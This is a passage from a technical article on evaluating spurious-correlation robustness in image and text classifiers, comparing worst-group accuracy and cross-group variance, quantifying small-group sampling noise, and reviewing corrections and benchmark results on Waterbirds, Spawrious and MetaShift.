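| Plants | 78.6 ± 1.6 | 83.2 ± 0.4 | 59.5 ± 1.0 |
| Aerial images | 67.0 ± 2.6 | 58.3 ± 2.7 | 55.5 ± 1.6 |
| Textures | 54.3 ± 4.7 | 33.3 ± 3.1 | 4.3 ± 0.9 |

When the number of groups increased from 4 to 16, worst-group accuracy rose on four of the six datasets, although the rise for dogs is well within the margin of error. When the number increased from 16 to 64, it fell on all six. When Mussard and colleagues instead chose the settings by the mean of the three lowest group accuracies, the figure for birds rose with each increase, from 85% to 92% to 94%.

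Every column has a different task and different training data, so neither the rises nor the falls isolate the effect of sampling noise. Telling eight classes apart is harder than telling two apart, but Mussard and colleagues suggest that a greater variety of classes and styles makes a model rely less on spurious correlations. A clean test would keep the model fixed and vary only the number and size of the test groups. A minimum over many noisy accuracies does tend to be low, as noted in the appendix, but worst-group accuracy need not be lower on a benchmark with more groups.

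The noise also affected tuning in these experiments. With 64 groups, on four of the six datasets, settings chosen by ordinary validation accuracy gave higher worst-group accuracy on the test set than settings chosen by validation worst-group accuracy. The difference was clearest for plants, at 64.3% compared with 59.5%. Mussard and colleagues explain that a minimum that is very noisy, or stuck near zero, is of little use for identifying better settings.

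### Which measure suffers more

With one tiny group and no true differences, the variance gives a false alarm more often than worst-group accuracy does. In the example with 20 test examples, an error of 10 points or more in either direction raises the variance to at least 25, which happens in 25% of test sets. Worst-group accuracy falls to 80% or less in only 13% of test sets. But when worst-group accuracy is wrong, it is off by the small group's full error, while the standard deviation across four groups rises by only half that amount.

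Many small groups are worse for the minimum. Suppose every group has 20 test examples and a true accuracy of 90%:

| Number of groups | Expected variance | Typical deviation of the variance from that value | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 38 | 83% |
| 16 | 45 | 17 | 77% |
| 100 | 45 | 7 | 70% |

The excess in the variance stays at 45 however many groups there are, and the measured variance gets closer to that value as the number of groups grows. An evaluator can therefore estimate the excess and subtract it, as "Correcting for small groups" explains. The lowest measured accuracy keeps falling as groups are added, and with 100 groups a model that is equally good on all of them appears to have a 20-point failure.

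Suppose instead that the model truly fails on the tiny group, with a true accuracy of 60% on the group of 20 and 90% on each of the three groups of 2,000. The small group will almost certainly have the lowest measured accuracy, so the bias in the minimum is negligible. The measured worst-group accuracy is still noisy, though, and falls between 40% and 80% in about 96% of test sets. The true variance is 225 and the expected measured variance is 255, but over that same range of results the measured variance runs from about 25 to 625.

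Twenty examples are enough to detect a failure this large, but too few to measure its size precisely. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 90% or more in only 0.4% of test sets of this size, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 60% or less in 0.04%. Worst-group accuracy is more useful here than variance, if the evaluator reports the group's size with it. A variance of 25 could mean that the group scored either 80% or 100%, and if there were many groups, the failure would hardly raise the variance.

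Because of both biases, evaluators can make a model look more robust by leaving out small groups. In the example where the model's true accuracy is 90% on all four groups, dropping the group of 20 would cut the expected variance from 11.6 to 0.45 and raise the expected worst-group accuracy from 87.0% to 89.4%. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness measure should not improve merely because someone has discarded data about group membership. If the model's true accuracy on the small group were 60%, dropping that group would still give 0.45 and 89.4%, and neither measure would reflect the model's poor performance on it.

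## Correcting for small groups

An evaluator who keeps the small groups can estimate the noise and subtract it, report an interval, collect more test examples, or use a measure that depends less on a single group, though each option has its own drawbacks.

### Subtracting the noise from the variance

The measured variance exceeds the true variance, on average, by the mean of the groups' sampling variances. Lum and colleagues therefore estimate that excess and subtract it. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and it later became popular for combining the results of separate studies. With accuracies written as fractions, the corrected variance is

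$$\max\left(0,\;\mathrm{Var}(a)-\frac1K\sum_g\hat\sigma_g^2\right),\qquad \hat\sigma_g^2=\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}.$$

The subtraction can give a negative number, but a variance cannot be negative, so negative results become zero. If accuracies are in per cent, the 1 in $1-a_g$ becomes 100.

Here is the calculation for an invented test set with only 20 waterbirds on land:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy (%) | Squared deviation from 90 | Estimated sampling variance |
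|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 500 | 470 | 94 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 16 | 80 | 100 | 80.00 |
| Landbirds on water | 1,000 | 910 | 91 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Landbirds on land | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95 | 25 | 0.24 |

The measured variance is 142/3 = 47.3 squared points. The mean sampling variance is 20.5, nearly all of it from the group of 20, and subtracting it leaves a corrected variance of 26.8. This correction lowers the standard deviation from 6.9 to 5.2 points.

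The result depends heavily on how many of those 20 images the model gets right:

| Correct out of 20 | Measured variance | Estimated noise | Difference | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 18 | 5.7 | 11.8 | −6.1 | 0 |
| 16 | 47.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| 12 | 280.7 | 30.5 | 250.1 | 250.1 |

The first row shows a flaw in the noise estimate. When a group scores 100%, $a_g(1-a_g)$ is zero, so the estimated noise is zero. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets all 20 images right in 12% of test sets. A group of one example always scores 0% or 100%, so the formula never subtracts anything for it, even though groups of this size are the noisiest. Lum and colleagues point out that many groups in the Adult Income data contain only one person when race is combined with ten-year age bands.

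A standard adjustment for proportions estimates the noise as if the group had two more right answers and two more wrong ones. A score of 20 out of 20 then counts as 22 out of 24, which gives a sampling variance of 31.8 and lowers the corrected variance in the first row from 13.5 to 5.5. The adjustment overstates the noise if the model really is almost perfect on that group.

Replacing negative results with zero also brings back some of the upward bias. In the earlier example of three large groups fixed at 90% and a group of 20 with a true accuracy of 90%, the measured variance averages 11.3 and the corrected variance still averages 5.6. More than half of that 5.6 comes from test sets where the small group scores 100%. An evaluator who averages corrected variances over several datasets should keep the negative values until after averaging.

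Readers can apply the correction to a published variance without knowing the per-group accuracies, as long as the test groups all have the same size $n$. In per cent, the mean sampling variance is then

$$\frac{\bar a(100-\bar a)-\frac{K-1}{K}\mathrm{Var}(a)}{n}.$$

SpuCo Dogs has 500 test images in each group. By this formula, noise accounts for about 2.2 of the 6.5 squared percentage points of variance published for upweighting (UW), but only 2.6 of the 603.9 published for ERM. The correction therefore matters most for methods with low variance.

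### Intervals for the variance

A corrected variance of 26.8 could still be far from the true value, so it should be reported with a confidence interval. Evaluators usually compute one with the bootstrap, which simulates drawing new test sets. They draw $n_g$ examples at random with replacement from each group and recompute the variance. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

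The ordinary bootstrap gives wrong results for this purpose because each resample contains noise from two sources. A group's accuracy on the original test set, $a$, differs by chance from its true accuracy, $p$. Its accuracy on each resample, $a^*$, then differs by chance from $a$.

- Drawing the original test set contributes a sampling variance of $p(1-p)/n$.
- Resampling contributes $a(1-a)/n$, which averages $p(1-p)/n-p(1-p)/n^2$ over possible test sets.

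Together they give

$$\sigma^{*2}=\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}-\frac{p(1-p)}{n^2},$$

almost twice the original amount. Subtracting the noise once therefore leaves about half of it in every resample. Lum and colleagues' double-corrected estimator subtracts the full amount, with $a^*$ in place of the unknown $p$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a^*)-\frac1K\sum_g\left(\frac{2}{n_g}-\frac{1}{n_g^2}\right)a_g^*(1-a_g^*).$$

They tested the three kinds of interval on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 people each or ranged from 10 to 90 people. True accuracy was either 80% in every group or evenly spaced from 10% to 90%, which gives a true variance of 550 squared percentage points. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

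| True accuracies | People per group | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All equal | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros result from noise. With 50 people per group and a true accuracy of 80%, each round of noise adds 1,600/50 = 32 squared points to the variance. The resampled variances lie around 64 without correction and around 32 with a single correction. Across 100 groups, they vary too little for either interval to reach zero, so both strongly indicate a difference that doesn't exist.

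These simulations don't show that the method works as well for four groups. Resampling 20 correct answers always gives 20 correct answers, so a group that scores 100% adds no noise to the bootstrap, and neither correction subtracts anything for it. If the group of 20 scores 100% in the example where true accuracy is 90% everywhere, the interval would lie near 25 squared points and exclude the true value of zero. This alone makes the interval wrong in 12% of test sets. Lum and colleagues tested only one way of forming bootstrap intervals, and suggest trying others, along with estimators from meta-analysis.

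In their example with the Adult Income data, the correction changes the conclusion. They examined the income classifier from the previous section across eight age groups, five racial groups and the 40 combinations of the two. One of their measures was the true positive rate, the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the classifier identifies. Without correction, the 95% intervals for the variance of this rate lay above zero for both age and race, so the classifier seemed clearly to serve some groups worse than others, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

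That doesn't show that the classifier treats the groups equally. Only the high earners in each group count towards the true positive rate, and the oldest age group has only about 15 people in all, so even a serious difference would be hard to detect. The upper end of the interval shows how large a disparity the data still allows.

### Intervals for worst-group accuracy

An ordinary confidence interval around the lowest score is misleading because the evaluator picked that group after seeing the results. If all groups have the same true accuracy, one still scores lowest by chance, and the interval around its score is too low.

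Himmelreich and colleagues use bounds that take every group into account:

$$\text{lower: }\min_g\left(a_g-1.64\,\hat\sigma_g\right),\qquad \text{upper: }\min_g\left(a_g+1.64\,\hat\sigma_g\right).$$

With the multiplier 1.64, each group's bound has a 5% chance of error. Himmelreich and colleagues set aside the problem of testing many groups at once when they introduce these formulas, but the problem affects only the upper bound. The lower bound is the minimum over all groups, so it can never exceed the bound for the truly worst group. That group's bound is too high in only 5% of test sets, so the minimum is too high at most that often, however many groups there are. The upper bound is too low if chance reduces the measured accuracy of any one of the $K$ groups far enough, which becomes more likely as $K$ grows.

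A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% among the groups. It raises the multiplier for the upper bound to 2.24 for four groups, 2.73 for 16 and 3.29 for 100. Applied to the invented test set above, the bounds are:

| Group | Images | Accuracy (%) | Lower bound (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 500 | 94 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Waterbirds on land | 20 | 80 | 65.3 | 100 |
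| Landbirds on water | 1,000 | 91 | 89.5 | 93.0 |
| Landbirds on land | 2,000 | 95 | 94.2 | 96.1 |

Worst-group accuracy therefore lies between 65% and 93%, with about a 5% chance of error at each end. The upper end comes from landbirds on water, because 20 waterbirds on land are too few to rule out a high accuracy for that group. With 200 waterbirds on land and the same score of 80%, the range would be 75% to 86%.

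For very small groups, exact binomial bounds are safer than these formulas, which rely on a normal approximation. If 16 out of 20 predictions are correct, the exact lower bound is 60%, while the formula gives 65%. If all 20 are correct, the exact bound is 86%, while the formula gives 100%.

The choice of bound as a score affects developers' incentive to collect data. A model with very little data on a group can get a high upper bound, so Himmelreich and colleagues warn that using this score may discourage data collection. Scoring by the lower bound encourages it, because more examples usually narrow the margin. When they retrained models on increasingly large samples of the critical group in standard fairness datasets, both scores tended to rise. But the models also improved, so the experiment doesn't isolate the incentive to collect test data.

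Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary when groups overlap, as they do in CivilComments, but a bootstrap can account for the overlap. The evaluator resamples whole comments, divides each group's change in accuracy by its standard error, and records the largest change in each resample. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the Bonferroni multiplier. Himmelreich and colleagues also cite John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, who use a bootstrap to bound a model's performance on many groups at once.

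Another option is partial pooling, which moves each noisy accuracy towards the mean of the groups. A common rule multiplies the group's deviation from the mean by $v/(v+\hat\sigma_g^2)$, where $v$ is the corrected variance. In the invented test set, accuracy on the 20 waterbirds on land is 80%, which is 10 points below the mean. The rule keeps 26.8/(26.8 + 80), or about a quarter, of that shortfall, so the estimate becomes 87.5%. Pooling gives better estimates on average, but if the model really is failing on that group, pooling makes the failure look smaller. Pooling also needs a reliable value of $v$, which is hard to get from four groups.

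### Testing hundreds of groups

With hundreds or thousands of groups, even a careful interval for the minimum may be too wide to be useful. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, study tests of whether the largest difference between any group's performance and the average exceeds a fixed threshold. They prove that, with test examples drawn at random, any reliable test of this kind needs a number of examples at least proportional to the number of groups.

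They avoid this limit by replacing the gap in the single worst group with conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average gap over the worst-served share of groups. The test decides whether this average is zero or at least $\epsilon$. The number of examples it needs grows at most with the square root of the number of groups.

For the 2,592 groups in the example from the previous section, the square root is about 51. These figures describe how the requirement grows, and the actual number of examples also depends on $\epsilon$ and on constant factors. The evaluator can also choose how much each group counts. If the weights $w_g$ add up to 1, the requirement grows as

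$$\left(\sum_g w_g^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

which equals the square root of the number of groups when all weights are equal and is smaller otherwise.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues get a stronger result for evaluators who can choose which groups to sample instead of drawing examples at random. If they can get two examples from any group, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of groups. It grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, compared with $K/\epsilon^2$ for estimating the largest gap. For a gap of 10 points and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples instead of 259,200 when there are 2,592 groups. With only four groups, as in Waterbirds, the method doesn't help, because it needs 10,000 examples instead of 400.

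The test can therefore overlook a failure confined to one group. Suppose a model is 40 points less accurate than average on one of 2,592 groups and close to average on the rest. Over the worst 5% of groups, about 130, the average gap is 0.3 points. The test also treats groups far above and far below the average alike, so a positive result doesn't by itself identify an underserved group.

### Enlarging, merging and leaving out groups

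Only more test data reduces the noise itself. *WILDS* tripled the CivilComments test set by moving comments from the original training data, which cut every standard error by about 42%. The smallest of the 16 groups, toxic comments that mention one of the less common religions, now has 520 test comments. ERM is 57.4% accurate on them, with a standard error of 2.2 points. With a third of the comments, the standard error would be 3.8 points. However, this leaves a smaller training set, and models most need training examples for rare groups.

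Merging groups keeps all the training data but loses detail. WILDS formed "other religions" by combining comments that mention Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, atheists or any other religion besides Christianity and Islam. It also combined five labels for sexual orientation and gender into one LGBTQ identity. An accuracy of 57.4% on 520 comments could mean about the same accuracy for every religion in the group, or 65% on 400 comments and 32% on the other 120. As with worst-class accuracy, merging can only raise the true minimum accuracy across groups or leave it unchanged.

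Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, write that merging a small group with a similar one may help in training when there would otherwise be too few examples to learn from. For evaluation, they recommend dividing groups as finely as possible, and collecting more demographic labels if the existing ones are too coarse. An evaluator can follow both pieces of advice by reporting the merged accuracy with its narrower interval and the separate accuracies with their wider ones.

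Leaving a group out loses the most information. WILDS cites baseline results to justify omitting comments about psychiatric or mental illness, but those results are weak evidence about a later model trained in a different way. In 2026, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* still computes worst-group accuracy from the same eight identities. If a new method wrongly flagged most harmless comments about depression as toxic, its score on this benchmark might not change.

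Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups from an evaluation may further marginalize already marginalized people. If a group is too small to measure its accuracy well, an evaluator can still report the number of correct answers, the size of the group and an exact confidence interval. WILDS suggests generating comments from templates to test combinations of identities that are too rare in the data. Templates can produce as many examples as needed, but accuracy on them may differ from accuracy on comments people write.

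A related method keeps every group but reduces the influence of small ones. Michael Kearns and coauthors multiply each group's gap from overall accuracy by the group's share of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate on a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is only 0.7 points. If the evaluator collects more data until the group makes up 20%, the weighted gap rises to 14 points, although the model is no worse. With a limit of 1 point, even a gap of 100 points would pass for a group that makes up less than 1% of the data.

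### Averaging several low groups

Because the lowest group accuracy is so noisy, an evaluator could average several of the lowest accuracies instead. Mussard and colleagues propose top-M worst-group accuracy, the mean accuracy of the $M$ worst groups. They use it only to choose a model's settings on the validation set, and judge the final model by ordinary worst-group accuracy on the test set.

They tried $M=3$ with the training method that trims groups to equal size. The table shows the change in test worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing settings by the accuracy of the single lowest group. The differences are calculated from the published averages.

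| Dataset | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | +2.6 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Birds | +0.7 | −1.5 | +10.0 |
| Dogs | +1.8 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Plants | +3.9 | −0.3 | +7.3 |
| Aerial images | −3.3 | +5.0 | +3.5 |
| Textures | −4.2 | +6.7 | +2.3 |
| Mean | +0.2 | +1.8 | +4.0 |

With 64 groups, the new rule did better on five of the six datasets, and it beat selection by ordinary accuracy on all six. Only the gains for birds and plants are well outside the margins of error. With 16 groups, results improved on three datasets and got slightly worse on three. With four groups there is little reason to expect a benefit, because the mean of the three lowest leaves out only the best group and is close to group-balanced accuracy.

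The improvement with many groups fits the way the researchers searched for settings. Their search program used the scores of earlier settings to choose what to try next. The minimum accuracy could not guide this choice when it stayed near zero, which is less likely to happen with an average of three groups.

If the same average were used as a final measure, it could hide a complete failure on one group. Three groups at 0%, 90% and 90% have a mean of 60%, the same as three groups at 60%. Other measures also reduce the effect of noise but can hide failures. For a dataset of Amazon reviews, WILDS reports the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. Low accuracy on one reviewer by chance can hardly affect this percentile, but it would also stay the same if the model failed completely on a few reviewers already below it.

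### Choosing models on small validation groups

Noise in the validation set matters even when the test set is large, because it affects which model the developer tests. Validation groups are often much smaller than test groups. SpuCo Dogs has 20 times as many aligned as conflicting training images. A validation set with the same proportions and 500 images in each aligned group would have only 25 in each conflicting group, so one image would change a conflicting group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be 8 points.

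Some test sets also have groups this small. *ASPIRE* (2023) introduced a test set with 25 "spurious" and 25 "non-spurious" images for each of the 15 classes in Hard ImageNet, a dataset with several spurious correlations per class.

Trying more settings inflates the best score on a small group. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and chose the combination and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on a validation group of 25. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 96%, and choosing it would be no better than choosing at random. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the best score would be less inflated, but the choice could still be mostly luck.

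Choosing models by average accuracy works poorly when there are only a few groups. When Idrissi and colleagues used average rather than worst-group validation accuracy to choose models, worst-group test accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, fell by 10 to 24 points depending on the method. But with Mussard and colleagues' 64 groups, ordinary accuracy often worked better than the minimum group accuracy. The minimum, though noisy, is still the better guide when one or two groups are far behind the rest. With dozens of similar groups, an average of the lowest few accuracies is safer.

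A developer can also estimate the difference between two models more precisely by comparing them image by image, which requires only keeping their individual predictions. Suppose two models score 87% and 81% on a group of 100 images. Treating the scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 5.2 points. But if the better model is right on 8 images that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 2 that the other gets right, only those 10 images distinguish them, and the standard error falls to 3.1 points. The 6-point difference is then almost twice its standard error, which is still weak evidence for a choice among 50 models.

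## How methods rank under each measure

Liu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy and variance for 13 settings, counting each subset of MetaShift and Spawrious separately. In 10 of the 13, the method with the lowest variance also has the highest worst-group accuracy. The clearest exception is the original Waterbirds, the best-known of the datasets.

### Winners in the 13 settings

Each setting has results for 7 to 11 methods, all built on ResNet-50, a type of image network. The last column of the table shows the rank correlation between the two measures across all the methods, calculated from the published figures. A value of 1 means the two measures rank the methods in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed.

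| Setting | Test groups | Methods | Lowest variance | Highest worst-group accuracy (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95% | 4 | 11 | SupER (6.0) | DFR (89.7) | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds-100% | 4 | 11 | SupER (16.0) | SupER (79.7) | 0.92 |
| SpuCo Dogs | 4 | 10 | UW (6.5) | UW (84.7) | 0.95 |
| MetaShift (a) | 2 | 7 | CnC (2.3) | CnC (81.1) | 0.96 |
| MetaShift (b) | 2 | 7 | SupER (13.1) | SupER (78.4) | 0.93 |
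| MetaShift (c) | 2 | 7 | SupER (7.7) | SupER (77.6) | 0.86 |
| MetaShift (d) | 2 | 7 | SupER (49.4) | SupER (71.4) | 0.96 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, easy | 4 | 11 | GALS (12.6) | CnC (90.0) | 0.84 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, medium | 4 | 9 | SupER (92.1) | SupER (80.3) | 0.54 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, hard | 4 | 11 | SupER (41.2) | SupER (83.8) | 0.98 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, easy | 8 | 11 | SupER (22.8) | SupER (87.4) | 0.83 |
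| Spawrious many-to-many, medium | 8 | 11 | SupER (33.8) | SupER (83.4) | 0.73 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, hard | 8 | 11 | CnC (47.1) | SupER (79.9) | 0.96 |

Two of the three disagreements involve near-ties in worst-group accuracy. On the easy one-to-one subset, CnC leads GALS by only 0.9 points. On the hard many-to-many subset, SupER leads CnC by 1.2 points (79.9 ± 4.7 against 78.7 ± 4.9), well within the variation between training runs. SupER's average accuracy on that subset is also higher, at 91.4% compared with 88.8%. Because the eight test groups are equally large, SupER must lead CnC by an average of about 2.8 points on the other seven groups. That is more than its lead on the worst group, which is why its variance is higher.

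The agreement in the other ten settings is weaker evidence than it looks, for three reasons. SupER ranks first in eight of them, so most of the agreement comes from one method. Four of the 13 settings have only two test groups, where the mean and variance determine the worst-group accuracy. Finally, SupER's published variances come from models selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which probably favours models with similar accuracy across groups.

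There is also slightly less evidence than the number of methods suggests. In the many-to-many subsets of Spawrious, every training group has 3,168 images, so upweighting rare groups (UW) gives the same results as ERM. Liu and colleagues also omit the results for GALS on SpuCo Dogs, and for LfF and JTT on the medium one-to-one subset, because they were consistently poor or unstable after tuning.

That medium subset has the lowest rank correlation, 0.54, because of methods with moderate variance and low accuracy. ERM and UW have the same published variance, 109.8, but UW is 4.5 points more accurate on the worst group (67.9% against 63.4%) and 5.9 points on average (82.6% against 76.7%). The identical variances could be a coincidence or a copying error, since both are arithmetically possible. Either way, the two methods tie when ranked by variance.

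### Waterbirds-95% in full

All figures in this table are from Liu and colleagues, except the ranks.

| Method | Worst group (%) | Rank | Average (%) | Variance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 89.7 ± 2.4 | 1 | 93.6 ± 0.6 | 14.2 | 4 |
| UW | 89.3 ± 1.5 | 2 | 94.5 ± 0.9 | 12.7 | 3 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 3 | 93.2 ± 0.4 | 28.0 | 6 |
| CnC | 86.5 ± 5.9 | 4 | 91.0 ± 0.5 | 16.3 | 5 |
| JTT | 86.4 ± 1.0 | 5 | 89.5 ± 0.5 | 6.1 | 2 |
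| SupER | 84.4 ± 2.3 | 6 | 87.3 ± 0.6 | 6.0 | 1 |
| LfF | 79.1 ± 2.5 | 7 | 91.9 ± 0.7 | 89.2 | 7 |
| IRM | 76.2 ± 6.3 | 8 | 89.4 ± 0.9 | 127.2 | 9 |
| GALS | 75.4 ± 2.2 | 9 | 89.0 ± 0.5 | 126.7 | 8 |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1 ± 7.1 | 10 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 154.6 | 10 |
| ERM | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 11 | 90.7 ± 1.0 | 245.9 | 11 |

The published average is probably accuracy over all test images, where landbirds count for more, although the table's caption calls it "average group accuracy". It can't be the unweighted mean of the four groups, because with a worst group at 64.9% and a variance of 245.9, that mean is at most 88.4% for ERM, below the published 90.7%.

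SupER has the lowest variance and also the lowest average accuracy of all eleven methods, including ERM. The published figures even limit how well it can do on its best group. For four groups, the highest and lowest accuracies can differ by at most $\sqrt{6v}$, which is 6.0 points for a variance of 6.0. SupER's best group is therefore at most 90.4% accurate, while DFR's worst group is 89.7% accurate. DFR is at least roughly as good on every group and better on most, yet three methods have a lower variance. (The comparison treats averages over runs as a single model, and DFR had the advantage of group labels.)

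Both measures divide the methods into the same two sets. Six methods have worst-group accuracy above 84% and variance below 30, and five have worst-group accuracy below 80% and variance above 80. The disagreement is inside the first set. Adding average accuracy to the comparison shows why:

| Rank correlation with worst-group accuracy | All eleven methods | Six best on the worst group | Other five |
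|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 0.75 | −0.54 | 0.90 |
| High average accuracy | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

A group's accuracy can be low because the model is inaccurate overall or because that group lies far below the others. Among the five weaker methods, average accuracies differ by at most 2.9 points, but the standard deviation across groups ranges from 9.4 to 15.7 points, so the spread determines which method has the lowest worst-group accuracy. Among the six better methods, the standard deviation ranges only from 2.4 to 5.3 points and average accuracies differ by up to 7.2 points, so average accuracy determines which method has the lowest worst-group accuracy.

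The correlation of −0.54 is weak evidence of a general pattern, because six methods in random order would produce one at least this negative about 15% of the time. Several ranks are also near ties. DFR and UW differ by 0.4 points in worst-group accuracy, and CnC and JTT by 0.1. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact correlation, and it suggests that variance becomes less useful for choosing between methods once they have all closed most of the gap.

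The aim of *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, more uniform accuracy at a similar average, suggests a useful restriction. Comparing the Waterbirds methods only with others of similar average accuracy gives three sets:

| Average accuracy | Order by worst-group accuracy | Order by variance |
|---|---|---|
| 93.2% to 94.5% | DFR, UW, Group DRO | UW, DFR, Group DRO |
| 90.7% to 91.9% | CnC, LfF, CVaR DRO, ERM | CnC, LfF, CVaR DRO, ERM |
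| 89.0% to 89.5% | JTT, IRM, GALS | JTT, GALS, IRM |

The two orders now differ only in how they rank DFR against UW and IRM against GALS, and the methods in each pair are less than a percentage point apart in worst-group accuracy. SupER is left out because no other method has an average accuracy close to its 87.3%. Without that restriction on average accuracy, SupER ranks higher on variance than its performance on this dataset justifies.

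### Whether 6.0 is lower than 6.1

SupER has the lowest variance, but only by 0.1 squared percentage points over JTT. Their standard deviations differ by about 0.02 percentage points.

Sampling noise is much larger than that. If SupER is about 87% accurate on every group, the sampling variance is 1.8 for each group of 642 waterbirds and 0.5 for each group of 2,255 landbirds. Subtracting the mean of these four sampling variances, about 1.1, from the variance across groups leaves about 4.9 for SupER and, by the same calculation, about 5.1 for JTT.

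The correction doesn't show which method has the lower variance, because the noise also makes the measured variance uncertain. A new test set of the same size would typically change it by 2 to 3.5 squared points, depending on which groups are furthest from the mean. Testing both methods on the same images cancels some of this noise, but a difference of 0.1 is still far too small to rank them.

Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. Liu and colleagues give a standard deviation for every accuracy in the table but none for the variances. SupER's worst-group accuracy varied by 2.3 points between runs. If its group-balanced accuracy is about 87% and only the worst group's accuracy changes, a 2.3-point drop would raise the variance from 6.0 to about 11, and a 2.3-point gain would lower it to about 3. SupER and JTT are tied on this measure, and UW, DFR and CnC, with variances from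 12.7 to 16.3, are hard to tell apart.

The 5.3-point difference between DFR and SupER in worst-group accuracy is better supported. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both methods, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.2 to 1.4 points. Variation between runs is larger, at 2.4 and 2.3 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### What happened when the conflicting images were removed

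On Waterbirds-100%, which has no conflicting training images, SupER ranks first on both measures. Its worst-group accuracy is 17.6 points above the next best method's, and its standard deviation across groups is 4.0 points, compared with 18.6 for second-place CnC.

| Method | Waterbirds-95%, worst group (%) | Waterbirds-95%, variance | Waterbirds-100%, worst group (%) | Waterbirds-100%, variance |
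|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupER | 84.4 | 6.0 | 79.7 | 16.0 |
| JTT | 86.4 | 6.1 | 61.3 | 405.0 |
| CnC | 86.5 | 16.3 | 62.1 | 347.6 |
| UW | 89.3 | 12.7 | 56.4 | 536.2 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 | 28.0 | 56.5 | 495.1 |
| DFR | 89.7 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 573.0 |
| ERM | 64.9 | 245.9 | 46.4 | 778.1 |

These results count against the claim by Liu and colleagues that low variance indicates a model less influenced by spurious features. JTT and SupER had nearly the same variance on Waterbirds-95%, so by that claim JTT should also have stayed accurate when the training set had no conflicting images. Its worst-group accuracy fell by 25 points and its variance rose to 405. JTT gives extra weight to images that a first model gets wrong, which works well with 240 conflicting images in the training set. Without any, it has no images to upweight that would correct the second model's reliance on the background.

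JTT's low variance on Waterbirds-95% may still have correctly indicated that the model trained there relied little on the background. But the variance doesn't show how the model came to treat the groups equally, so it can't show whether JTT will do so on other training data.

Variance on Waterbirds-95% predicted worst-group accuracy on the harder Waterbirds-100% slightly better than worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% did. The rank correlations are 0.43 and 0.05, respectively. DFR, for example, ranked first in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% but tenth on Waterbirds-100%. Most of the advantage of variance comes from SupER, however, and without that method the 0.43 drops to 0.24. Ten or eleven methods are too few to conclude much from correlations of this size.

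The strongest evidence that SupER depends heavily on guidance from CLIP, a vision-language model, comes from experiments that change the guidance. CLIP highlights the parts of each image that match the words "a bird". When Liu and colleagues replaced "bird" with "animal", worst-group accuracy fell by 29.2 points on Waterbirds-95% and 44.8 points on Waterbirds-100%. Replacing it with "waterfowl" or "songbird" lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 2.8 points, probably because the highlighted regions stayed much the same. SupER's robustness doesn't come from CLIP's own predictions, since CLIP scored 41.6% and 47.9% on the worst groups of the two datasets when used directly as a classifier.

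Those experiments report only worst-group accuracy, so they don't show how the variance changed. They still support the claim better than the variance table does, because they vary the part of the method that is meant to exclude the background.

The claim is also limited to one kind of spurious feature. In all 13 settings, that feature is the background, which SupER can exclude by concentrating on the bird, dog or cat. In BFFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, the label is gender and the spurious attribute is age. Age belongs to the person in the picture, so the word "human" does not help SupER exclude it. SupER's accuracy on the conflicting groups was 62.8%, compared with 63.1% for CnC and 57.0% for ERM. Liu and colleagues pool the two conflicting groups and report no variance for this dataset, so a reader can't compute either measure. A reader who knew only the variance tables could easily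 expect SupER to do better on BFFHQ than it did.

### Spread as a test of the benchmark

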